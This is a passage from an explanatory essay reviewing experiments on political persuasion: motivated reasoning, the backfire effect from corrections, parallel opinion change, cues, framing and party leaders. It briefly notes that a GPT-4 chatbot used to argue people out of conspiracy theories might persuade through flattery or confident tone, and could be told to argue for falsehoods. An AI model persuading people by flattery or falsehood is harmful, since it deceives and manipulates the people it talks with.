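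So she rates the study that supports her view far above the one that opposes it, as the Stanford students did, although she has no bias. Yet the opposing study still lowers her confidence that the death penalty does not deter, from 90 to about 79 per cent. People can rate evidence harshly and still learn from it, so an experiment that records only their ratings will miss the learning.

Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that two sides could move apart after seeing the same mixed evidence, as they did in the 1979 experiment, even if both judged it without bias. The dispute is old. Kunda reports that in the 1970s critics managed to reinterpret all the research on motivated reasoning in terms of prior beliefs and expectations, and that some theorists gave up hope of settling it.

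Differences in values raise a similar problem. One argument Taber and Lodge used was that handgun accidents killed fewer than 15 children under six in a year, a tiny share of accidental deaths at that age. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, notes that a supporter of gun control might reject this argument simply because she cares more about those children than about the right to bear arms. Her rejection would reflect her values and would not show that she wanted to protect her opinion.

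### Experiments that tell the two apart

Researchers have tried four ways round this difficulty. The simplest is to ask people what they already believe and allow for it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand did this when they repeated the numeracy experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Other teams had tried to reproduce Kahan's result, and one succeeded, in Australia, while six failed and three got mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of those researchers that their sample was adequate. They then gave the problem to 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. Each participant saw a table about one of five contentious topics, such as illegal immigration or gun control.

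Numerate people read the tables better, and their advantage was practically the same whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, there was a hint of the opposite of Kahan's result. The less numerate half were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, while the gap for the more numerate half was only 2 points. That difference could be chance, but there was no sign that skill with numbers makes people more partisan. This study had twice the sample of the 2017 original, so it is better evidence, and there is now little support for the claim that clever people are the most biased, at least when reading tables of figures.

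Across the five topics, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political identity. After the researchers allowed for what participants already believed about the topic, the gap was 8.1 points. Prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. The 8.1 points may not all be due to wishful thinking, because a survey question measures prior belief only roughly, and some of the gap may come from beliefs that the question missed.

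Thaler (2022) avoided this problem in *The Fake News Effect* with messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. One question gave participants the American murder rate in 2008, the year before Barack Obama took office, and asked them to estimate the 2016 rate with a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then said that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. It came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to be from True News. Better answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

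Suppose a participant guesses 50 murders per million and then receives a message that the answer is greater. She has just said that higher and lower are equally likely, so by her own account True News and Fake News each had an even chance of sending this message. She should therefore trust it as much as she would trust the opposite message. The strength of her prior beliefs doesn't matter, because her guess already takes them into account.

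Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they rated messages favouring their own party 9 points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party (roughly 62 against 53 per cent, given the overall average). The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler ran the experiment again a year later with new participants and got the same result.

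Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. People's guesses tend to be wrong in the direction that suits them, so an accurate message usually points towards the other side's view and a false one points further towards their own. Half of the participants could revise their guess after the message, and they more often followed messages that suited their politics. People therefore became more partisan in response to messages that gave them no evidence about which source to trust.

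This is the best evidence that wishes distort how people judge information, but there is another possible explanation. People may first give a guess that is less partisan than their real belief, then return to that belief when they think harder. A congenial message would then seem more plausible to them even if their wishes had not distorted their judgment. Thaler admits that this is difficult to rule out, but found that people spent no longer thinking about congenial messages than about uncongenial ones.

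Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used another property of Bayesian updating, that the order of the evidence makes no difference. Multiplying the odds by 4 and then by one-third gives the same answer as multiplying in the reverse order. But a motivated reader who already knows that her party supports a bill can discount the arguments against it as she reads them. If she reads the arguments first, she does not yet know which ones she would like to discount. So if people reason this way, a party's endorsement should have more effect when it comes first.

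The researchers tested this with 1,500 Americans and six real ballot propositions, such as Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show one participant two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show another the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposition.

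An endorsement from the participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party, and an argument in favour raised it by about 5.5 points compared with one against. Participants also rated arguments that agreed with them as better. These results fit the manipulation view, but the endorsement had no more effect when it came first. The estimated effect was slightly smaller in that case, and the data were precise enough to rule out an increase of even 1 point. The participants seem to have used the endorsement as information, as the voter in the water rights example did.

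In a second experiment, researchers randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against a proposition, with a bonus if it was more persuasive than someone else's. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others only afterwards. Those who learned it afterwards ended up 7 points more favourable to the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew from the start, the gap was almost 12 points. Little and Nunnari estimate that about half of the extra gap arose during the reading, when people who knew they would argue for the proposition became more favourable to it relative to those who knew they would argue against it. The rest may have come from early learners moving towards their side twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument. So people preparing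 to argue a case seem to read somewhat like advocates, even when the case was assigned to them at random.

The null result in the first experiment has limits. The test works only if people who learn of an endorsement late cannot reinterpret what they have already read, and someone with a good memory might. Little and Nunnari also had to use propositions not already associated with one party, which excludes abortion and most other issues people argue about. And no experiment of this kind can detect people whose starting beliefs came from wishful thinking years ago and who have reasoned well from them ever since. Such people should at least come to agree as more evidence arrives.

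Kim studied a bitterly partisan issue and tried to change people's motive for reasoning about it. In two experiments, 6,020 Americans read about whether the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, was raising or slowing the growth of health costs. Kim chose costs because Democrats and Republicans said they cared about them equally, which removes most of the problem of differing values.

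In the first experiment, with 1,514 people, both parties moved towards the position in the message. Disagreement between them shrank by about 4 points on average. Weak evidence had less effect than strong evidence but did not make people more partisan. Kunda's limit suggests that it should have, since weak evidence is easier to explain away. People did not forget unwelcome facts faster than welcome ones. After 80 and 160 days, most of the effect of both kinds had gone.

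In the second experiment, with 4,506 people, Kim first asked half of the partisans to write about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and the other half to write about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. Some of the messages included insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic", but made the same points as the polite versions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions of the law in the intended direction.

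| | Message suits the reader's party | Message goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader has criticised own party, polite message | 4 | 6 |
| Reader has criticised the other party, or message contains insults, or both | 7 | 3 |

In the calm setting, opinions changed almost exactly as much as a simulation of unbiased Bayesians predicted. In the hostile settings, Democrats and Republicans ended about 5 points further apart than if they had read nothing.

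Even the hostile readers may have been rational, since a writer who calls people idiots is probably a less reliable guide to health costs. But that cannot explain the effect of the writing task, which came before the message and told participants nothing about it. Republicans who had criticised their own party became 6 points more favourable to the law after reading a polite message in its favour. The same message had no effect on Republicans who had just written about what they disliked in the Democrats. This difference is good evidence that a motive affected how they responded, although the study covered one issue and used volunteers from an online work site, and Kim did not check whether the extra disagreement lasted.

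### How large the bias is

The word "mainly" makes premise 1 false. In a calm setting, people on both sides of a contested law learned from evidence about it, and people given endorsements and arguments on less contested questions used them much as a Bayesian would. Some bias does remain. Two quite different tests, one of reading tables and one of judging news sources, put it at 8 or 9 points on political questions, and it is larger among people who are angry or have a case to argue.

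A bias of 9 points is small on one occasion, but it could add up. A reader with Thaler's averages gives congenial reports a 62 per cent chance of being right and uncongenial ones 53 per cent. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent on a claim that she would like to be true. One report on each side should leave her at 50 per cent, but she moves to about 59 per cent. After ten independent reports on each side, she is at about 98 per cent. On these figures, the reports would have to run more than four to one against the claim before she fell below 50 per cent.

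The result changes if she knows her sources are good. Suppose she rates them 85 per cent reliable when they agree with her and 76 per cent when they do not, the same 9-point gap. Balanced reports still pull her towards the conclusion she wants, but two reports against it and one in favour lower her belief in it to about 36 per cent. Thaler's participants knew nothing about their sources, and the experiment did not show whether the gap is as wide for sources with a reputation. If it is, a biased reader can still follow evidence that clearly favours one side when her sources are reliable, but will mostly follow her wishes when she barely trusts them.

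Outside a laboratory, people choose what they read. In the later experiments the researchers chose for them, so we cannot tell from those experiments how far people protect their beliefs by avoiding the other side's arguments. The students in Taber and Lodge's study did avoid those arguments when they had the choice, despite instructions to be even-handed. Avoiding arguments is a different fault from the one in premise 1, because someone who reads only one side may reason quite well about what she reads. She can also still be persuaded if a good argument from the other side reaches her.

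Little and Nunnari suspect that researchers have been looking for motivated reasoning in the wrong people. In their experiments, arguing a case produced the bias, and politicians and activists argue cases every day, while ordinary voters seldom have to argue about a ballot proposition. This is a guess, because they did not test any politicians, but if they are right, premise 1 describes professional persuaders better than it describes their audience.

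## Do facts change minds?

Even with a bias of 8 or 9 points, facts could have a large effect on what people believe. Premise 2 of the manipulation view is that facts rarely change minds. For about a decade, many journalists and scholars believed the stronger claim that correcting a false political belief often makes people hold it more firmly. Researchers call this the backfire effect.

### The backfire effect

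The evidence came mainly from two political scientists, Nyhan and Reifler. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), they gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest realistic newspaper articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some of the articles also contained a correction. In autumn 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The corrected version also described the Duelfer Report, an official investigation that had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active programme to make them. All the students then said how strongly they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before the Americans arrived.

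Among conservatives, 32 per cent agreed after the plain article and 64 per cent after the corrected one. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Nyhan and Reifler thought that conservatives had thought of arguments against the correction and so ended up with more reasons for their view than they started with. They doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, since a distrustful reader should ignore a correction. But a reader can distrust a source enough to move away from whatever it reports, as Carla did because she thought her newspaper was wrong more often than right. Still, it would take an extreme distrust of the Associated Press, the supposed source of the article, to produce a shift this large.

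The sample was also small, with only 33 conservative students. If four of those who read the correction had answered differently, the gap would have nearly disappeared.

The second round, in spring 2006, had 197 students and mixed results. The correction about Iraqi weapons now worked on conservatives. A correction to Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired. Among the 60 conservatives, 36 per cent of those who did not see the correction agreed with the claim, against 67 per cent of those who did. Nyhan and Reifler also corrected the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, which liberals were more likely to believe. This persuaded conservatives and centrists but barely changed liberals' views. A fifth experiment, on a claim from a Michael Moore film, found nothing of note. The backfire effect appeared in two small experiments out of five.

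The paper became famous for those two. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complained that people had read the earlier paper as showing that all corrections do harm, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive. The experiments supported neither claim.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, also political scientists, then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarised subjects, where backfire should be easiest to find, and reused the article about Bush and Iraqi weapons. No correction backfired on any issue, but they did find a milder bias. They told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that people are especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicts the other side. On about 80 per cent of the issues, how far a correction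 moved people depended on their ideology.

The two teams then worked together on *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019), which tested fact-checking under conditions that ought to provoke resistance. A presidential election was less than six weeks away, and the claim being checked came from one of the candidates. In his 2016 speech accepting the Republican nomination, Donald Trump had said that crime was rising in America. Some participants read an article about birdwatching. Others read about the speech, on its own or with a fact-check citing official figures on the long fall in violent crime. In two further versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejected the figures, and in one of these he added that people should not trust the FBI, the source of the figures.

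Everyone then rated how crime had changed, from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more crime. The table gives the averages for the smaller of two samples, which had 1,203 people.

| | Birdwatching article | Speech with fact-check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 4.17 | 3.31 | −0.86 |
| Clinton supporters | 3.64 | 2.70 | −0.94 |
| Gap between them | 0.53 | 0.61 | |

Trump's supporters moved nearly as far as Clinton's, against their own candidate and during his campaign. The results were much the same in the second sample, of 2,983 people. Manafort's replies reversed between a third and a half of the movement among Trump supporters.

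Trump supporters also rated the article as less fair and less accurate when it contained the fact-check, and some of them trusted federal crime statistics less. An interviewer who asked only about the article would have concluded that they had rejected the fact-check.

Nyhan later concluded that backfire is "extremely rare in practice". He cited reviews of many experiments in which corrections had a moderate effect on factual beliefs, though a weaker one on real political questions. He also warned that journals' preference for positive results may have inflated the average. Even the insulting messages in Kim's study moved hostile readers about 3 points toward the evidence. The backfire effect was the best scientific support for the idea that facts are useless against a committed opponent, and very little evidence for the effect remains.

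### Moving in parallel

In the crime study, two groups who disagreed read the same facts, shifted their views in the same direction and still disagreed. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist who helped repeat the Stanford death penalty experiment, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that this is the normal result. He draws on a long series of randomised experiments in which people read an argument or evidence about a policy. He holds that Democrats and Republicans, young and old, all shift their views in the direction of the information and by about the same amount.

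Scott Adams had used Rand Paul's ideas about taxes to illustrate the sort of argument that listeners consider and then reject. The opening example in Coppock (2021), a draft of the book, is an experiment in which he and two colleagues showed people a real thousand-word newspaper article by Paul arguing for a flat tax. Among 860 people from an online work site, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and other policy professionals, who presumably had firmer views, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29.

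"The same direction" describes these results well, but "about the same amount" fits less well, because the Republicans on the work site moved twice as far as the Democrats, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. Coppock accepts that exact equality is easy to disprove and that some groups respond more than others. He firmly defends the claim that nobody moves backwards, and none of his experiments contradicts it.

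The usual effect of an article or a video is small, around 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice when arguing with people in person. Suppose that 70 of 100 people oppose the tram line before reading a good leaflet and 65 oppose it afterwards. Someone who gives the leaflet to each opponent and then asks whether they have changed their mind will hear "no" from 65 of the 70, or 93 per cent. Adams's belief that about 98 per cent of people never change their politics, whatever facts they hear, may come from experience like this. But a shift of 5 people in 100 would decide many elections.

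Comparing groups can mislead an observer too. Suppose that supporters of the tram think there is a 50 per cent chance that it will cut traffic, and opponents think there is a 33 per cent chance. Both then read a report that is twice as likely to appear if the tram will cut traffic as if it will not. The supporters' odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67 per cent, and the opponents' odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, or 50 per cent. The gap is 17 points both before and after the report. A pollster who measures only the gap will conclude that the report made no difference, although everyone who read it changed their mind by the right amount.

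This arithmetic does not justify disagreement forever. After six independent reports of the same strength, the two groups would be at 98 and 97 per cent. If Democrats and Republicans still disagree after years of one-sided evidence, there must be another cause. They may see different evidence, forget it, or trust it to different degrees, as Anna, Ben and Carla did with their newspaper.

People may instead be reasoning towards the answer they want. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discussed Coppock's book. Andrew Little, whose experiments on endorsements appeared earlier, suggested that motivated reasoning may be why opposed groups fail to converge. He also thought it had been a mistake to expect motivated reasoning to produce backfire, since in theory it should usually just weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence. On that view,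 the failure to find backfire is weak evidence about how biased people are. James Druckman added that Coppock neither measured people's motives nor varied them.

A more damaging objection is that the experiments leave out party cues, which Coppock agrees can push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. John Sides pointed out that most political messages outside a survey carry such cues, and that many American opinions have not moved in parallel. Coppock reports that support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by about 2.1 points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. On abortion, however, the two parties held nearly identical views in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved apart ever since, though some of that may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds. So people follow information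 when it reaches them without a party label, but it often comes with one.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Believers in conspiracy theories are supposed to be the hardest people to persuade. Many psychologists hold that such theories satisfy a need for certainty, control or a sense of being special, which evidence doesn't address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the evidence offered to believers had been poor. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and their reasons for believing it differ, so a general rebuttal may not address a particular person's reasons.

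They used an AI chatbot to fit the rebuttal to the person. Each participant described a conspiracy theory in their own words and explained what convinced them of it. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who believed it then had a three-round conversation with the chatbot, lasting about eight minutes on average. For some, the chatbot argued against their theory, starting from the reasons they had given. The control group talked with it about something unrelated. All of them knew they were talking to a machine.

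In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. That was roughly a fifth of the starting level, so the average believer went from a little over 80 to about 65 and still leaned towards the theory. About 27 per cent dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the controls. The difference was 12.3 points in a second experiment with a slightly different design, and 11 in a third with less attentive participants from a commercial survey panel.

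The change also lasted. Ten days and two months after the conversation, participants in the first experiment believed their theory about as much as they had right after it. About 14 per cent did not come back for follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories not discussed in the conversation fell by about 3 points.

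The effect held for theories tied to party politics, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election, where it was 10.6 points. It was weakest among people who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 11. A smaller effect in this group fits the psychologists' account, but that account also predicts that these people should not move at all, and they probably did.

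In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published a correction to the data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The summary still gives a fall of about 20 per cent that lasted two months, but the exact figures above come from the 2024 version and may change slightly.

It is less clear which part of the conversation changed people's minds. The control group rules out the effect of a pleasant eight-minute chat with a machine. But the chatbot had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so it could use patience, flattery or a confident tone as well as evidence. It does not seem to have used falsehoods. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the checked claims as true and the rest as misleading. The conversations worked better on people who trusted AI and institutions more, so some of the effect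 may have come from the chatbot's standing as a source, which is a cue rather than evidence. To isolate the effect of the evidence, an experimenter has to compare this chatbot with one that must persuade without giving any.

Whichever part it was, people shifted their views when someone answered their own reasons in detail. This is strong evidence against premise 2, although few people will ever get such an answer, and a chatbot can be told to argue for a falsehood in just as much detail.

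### Corrections that fade and votes that stay put

The best evidence on the other side begins with false beliefs that people kept despite having every chance to drop them. Nyhan cites a 2015 poll in which 42 per cent of Americans, and 51 per cent of Republicans, thought that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to end the rumour that he was born abroad. Belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

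Most corrections fade in this way. Coppock finds that after ten days a message keeps only a third to a half of its effect, so a typical shift of 5 points becomes about 2. In the one study that followed people for longer, the effect had not shrunk further by day 30. Meanwhile, a politician can repeat a false claim every week. Fact-checks also miss most of the people who need them. Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

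Because the effects of messages fade, the advantage goes to whoever can repeat a message most often, whether or not they are manipulating people. *Dynamic Persuasion*, a set of experiments on partisan media, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, so partisan messages need repeating too. A candidate with a loyal television channel has an advantage over a fact-checker with a website, and would have it even if voters were perfectly reasonable about everything they heard.

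Lack of access to accurate information doesn't fully explain why false beliefs last. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied the myth of widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election and found that few Americans get heavily one-sided news online. Trump supporters randomly chosen to see fact-checks also changed their views about fraud claims. Nyhan's preferred explanation for why the myth is so common is the steady flow of claims from politicians these voters trust.

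Adams would point to the second piece of evidence, that the fact-check about crime changed what Trump's supporters believed about crime but not their opinion of Trump. Nyhan and colleagues wondered whether people had already heard about his mistake before the experiment, so they ran another on the night of the first presidential debate. They asked online participants to watch the debate, then showed them Trump's claim that jobs were pouring out of Michigan and Ohio. Half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Among the 825 participants who supported either candidate, the fact-check made both sides' beliefs more accurate, and the beliefs of Trump's supporters changed at least as much as those of Clinton's. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the fact-check were a little less likely than those who hadn't to say that he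 had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him.

A reasonable voter might do the same. Suppose a woman agrees with Trump on seven of the ten issues she cares about and with Clinton on three. If she moves to Clinton's side on crime after reading the fact-check, she still agrees with Trump on six issues and votes for him. She may also have assumed all along that politicians exaggerate, so she learns little from catching one doing it. Corrections can change votes only among people who are nearly undecided, and few people are by that stage of a campaign.

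Vaccines are a harder case because beliefs about them seem to bear directly on the choice. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) describe experiments in which corrections made people's beliefs about COVID-19 vaccines more accurate without improving their attitude to the vaccines or making them more willing to be vaccinated. Perhaps the corrections dealt with rumours that were never the real reason for refusing. But people who give up an argument for a decision and keep the decision are behaving as premise 1 describes. This finding fits the manipulation view better than any other in the literature on corrections.

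Facts sometimes change opinions. Nyhan and Reifler list several earlier experiments on this. Giving people relevant information about education changed their views on school spending and teachers' pay. Telling people the true share of immigrants in the population, which most of them had got wrong, hardly changed what they thought about immigration. This is probably because people's views on school spending depend partly on how much schools already spend, while few people oppose immigration because of a particular percentage. A persuader who wants to change an opinion with facts therefore has to find out which facts the opinion rests on, as the chatbot did by asking.

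## Do emotions and mental shortcuts persuade better than arguments?

Finding out which facts an opinion rests on takes a persuader a lot of work. According to premise 3 of the manipulation view, it is easier to use emotions, cues and mental shortcuts. These can persuade, but the manipulation view requires them to persuade much better than arguments do. Researchers have only recently run experiments large enough to compare the two properly.

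### Shortcuts and gut feelings

The best-known list of shortcuts comes from Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist who trained with salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers to learn how they get people to say yes. In *Influence* (1984) he sorted their methods into six principles. People return favours, stick to their commitments, copy what others do, defer to authority, agree with those they like and want whatever is scarce. Cialdini thought these habits usually serve people well. For example, a crowded restaurant probably has decent food. But the habits fail when someone fakes the signal, as when a nightclub keeps a queue outside despite having plenty of room inside.

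Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser ran the classic experiment on commitment in California in 1966. They asked householders to put a large, ugly road safety billboard on their front lawns, and 17 per cent agreed. Among householders who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76 per cent agreed. Later reviews of many similar experiments found a much smaller average effect. Like much of the evidence for Cialdini's principles, the experiment also measured whether people agreed to a request, which they can do without changing their minds about anything.

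In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and then look for reasons to support them, much as a lawyer defends a client. In his most famous example, a brother and sister on holiday sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately call this wrong and mention the risk of birth defects or emotional harm. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, many say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

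Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants did not believe the affair would do no harm, so they did have a reason. In Haidt's model, people seldom overturn their own intuitions by reasoning on their own, but they often change their minds when another person makes them see the case differently. His theory therefore supports premise 1 more than it supports the conclusion that arguing is futile.

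### The student exam experiment

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the most influential theory that includes both arguments and cues, which proposes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they think little and rely on a cue, such as the speaker's standing. The route they take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the role of motivation in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981).

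In one experiment, 145 University of Missouri undergraduates sat in separate cubicles and listened to a recording over headphones. They believed they were judging its broadcast quality for a campus radio station. The speaker argued that all students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

The researchers varied three things. Half the students read that the university would introduce its new policies the following year, and half that it would do so in ten years, long after they had left. Half were told that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school. Half heard eight strong arguments, and half heard eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities.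 One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

The table shows how much each group favoured the exam afterwards. Zero is the average of everyone in the study, and 1 is about one standard deviation. Eighteen other students, who heard no recording, scored −0.18.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
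| Exam next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Exam in ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, students who heard strong arguments scored about 1.1 higher than those who heard weak ones, while the source made a difference of only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the arguments made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7. In that condition, weak arguments from the Commission did slightly better than strong arguments from the school class, though the gap could be chance.

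This is the strongest scientific version of premise 3. Most political questions are more like the exam in ten years than the exam next year, because one voter's opinion on a trade treaty will not change the treaty. If people think hard only about what affects them and what they can affect, cues will decide most of politics.

The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it first seems to. Each group had only about 18 students, and only two of the eight groups, those that heard strong arguments about next year's exam, ended up clearly more favourable than the students who had heard nothing. The students also judged the source by its arguments. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the author's qualifications 1.1 points higher if they believed he was an expert and 2.7 points higher if they had heard the strong arguments. It is also sensible for a student with nothing at stake to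 trust a national commission over a class of teenagers.

The same pattern appeared in other experiments. In Chaiken (1980), people with a stake in the question responded to the number of arguments, while people without a stake responded to how likeable the speaker was. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, got similar results with magazine advertisements that featured either sports stars or ordinary citizens.

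Researchers still disagree about what the pattern means. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that persuasion has only one route, in which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence. In the usual experiment the cue is a few words long and the arguments take several minutes to hear, so people who make little effort take in only the cue. When they made the information about the source long and complicated, it had more influence on people with a stake in the question. On this account, the uninvolved students were open to the same kind of influence as everyone else but stopped at the easiest piece of evidence.

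Johnson and Eagly pointed out that researchers had used "involvement" for different things, which makes the results hard to apply to politics. A student who may have to sit an exam has a practical stake, and people with a practical stake do respond to good arguments. But someone who cares about abortion is usually protecting a value, and people protecting a value tend to resist persuasion, so we can learn little about them from the exam experiment.

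### Repetition and framing

Le Bon advised leaders to affirm and repeat, and the evidence supports his advice on repetition. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, how likely various plausible statements were to be true. The students became more confident in the statements they had seen before, whether or not those statements were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and many laboratories have reproduced it. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that the effect occurs even when people know the right answer. Participants who knew that the skirt Scotsmen wear is called a kilt still found it a little more plausible that it was called a sari if they had just read that it was.

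Repeating a claim makes people rate it as somewhat more accurate, though the effect is usually small in politics. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2018) showed people invented news headlines and found that a single earlier exposure made the headlines seem more accurate, though most people still doubted them. Repetition did not make the statement that the Earth is a perfect square seem more accurate, but Doris Lacassagne and colleagues (2022) later detected a small effect even on claims that absurd. Repetition increases belief in true statements as much as in false ones.

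Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, think that the internet has made people rely much more on cues like this. They argue that readers who can't tell who is behind a post judge it by its popularity, by how much the author seems to be like them and by how often they have seen the claim. This is plausible, but most of their evidence concerns what people see and share, which is a poor guide to what they believe.

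Framing means presenting the same facts in different words. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 per cent chose it. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples from around the world and found an effect about half as large.

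Political opponents usually describe an issue in opposing ways, or frames. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) showed that people who heard only one side's frame moved towards that side's position, but people who heard both frames mostly chose the position that fitted their own values. Most framing experiments present only one side's frame, so they overestimate how much framing changes opinions in a contested campaign.

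### Party leaders

The most important cue for the manipulation view is a leader's endorsement. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same voters during a campaign. In the 2000 American election, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore attacked the plan. Lenz reports that people mostly kept their candidate and adopted that candidate's view of the plan. If they had chosen candidates by their policies, those who disliked the plan should have moved to Gore.

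Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) tested this in an experiment about Donald Trump, who had at various times taken both sides of many issues. They could therefore truthfully tell some Republicans that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Both groups moved toward the position they were told Trump held. The effect was strongest among Republicans who knew little about politics and those most attached to the party.

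But participants in that experiment had no other information. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand added arguments in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). In September 2021 they asked more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters about policies drawn from a list of 24, such as the estate tax and the death penalty. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against it, both, or neither.

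One message argued that the military should not use waterboarding on suspected terrorists, and cited a Senate report that such methods had rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some Republicans read it after learning that Trump approved of waterboarding. If a leader's cue stops people from reasoning, as many political scientists had assumed, the message should have had less effect on these Republicans.

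Writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Tappin and Rand explained that people moved towards their leader's position, but they also moved towards the arguments, and by a similar amount whether or not they had seen the leader's cue. The pattern held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly independently reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results. Premise 3 therefore holds for leaders' cues, but the experiment contradicts the idea that those cues override arguments.

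Other studies suggest that experiments like Barber and Pope's overstate the power of leaders. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played people immigration speeches by Obama and Trump and compared the effect with that of an actor reading the same words. Hearing the leader himself had an additional effect only when his message was unexpected and the listeners belonged to his party. Nomis Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large American experiments in which details of a policy weakened the influence of party cues. Conditions that made people think harder had no significant effect, although under the two-route model effort should matter. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news reports, which contain much more than the cue, barely changed most people's views.

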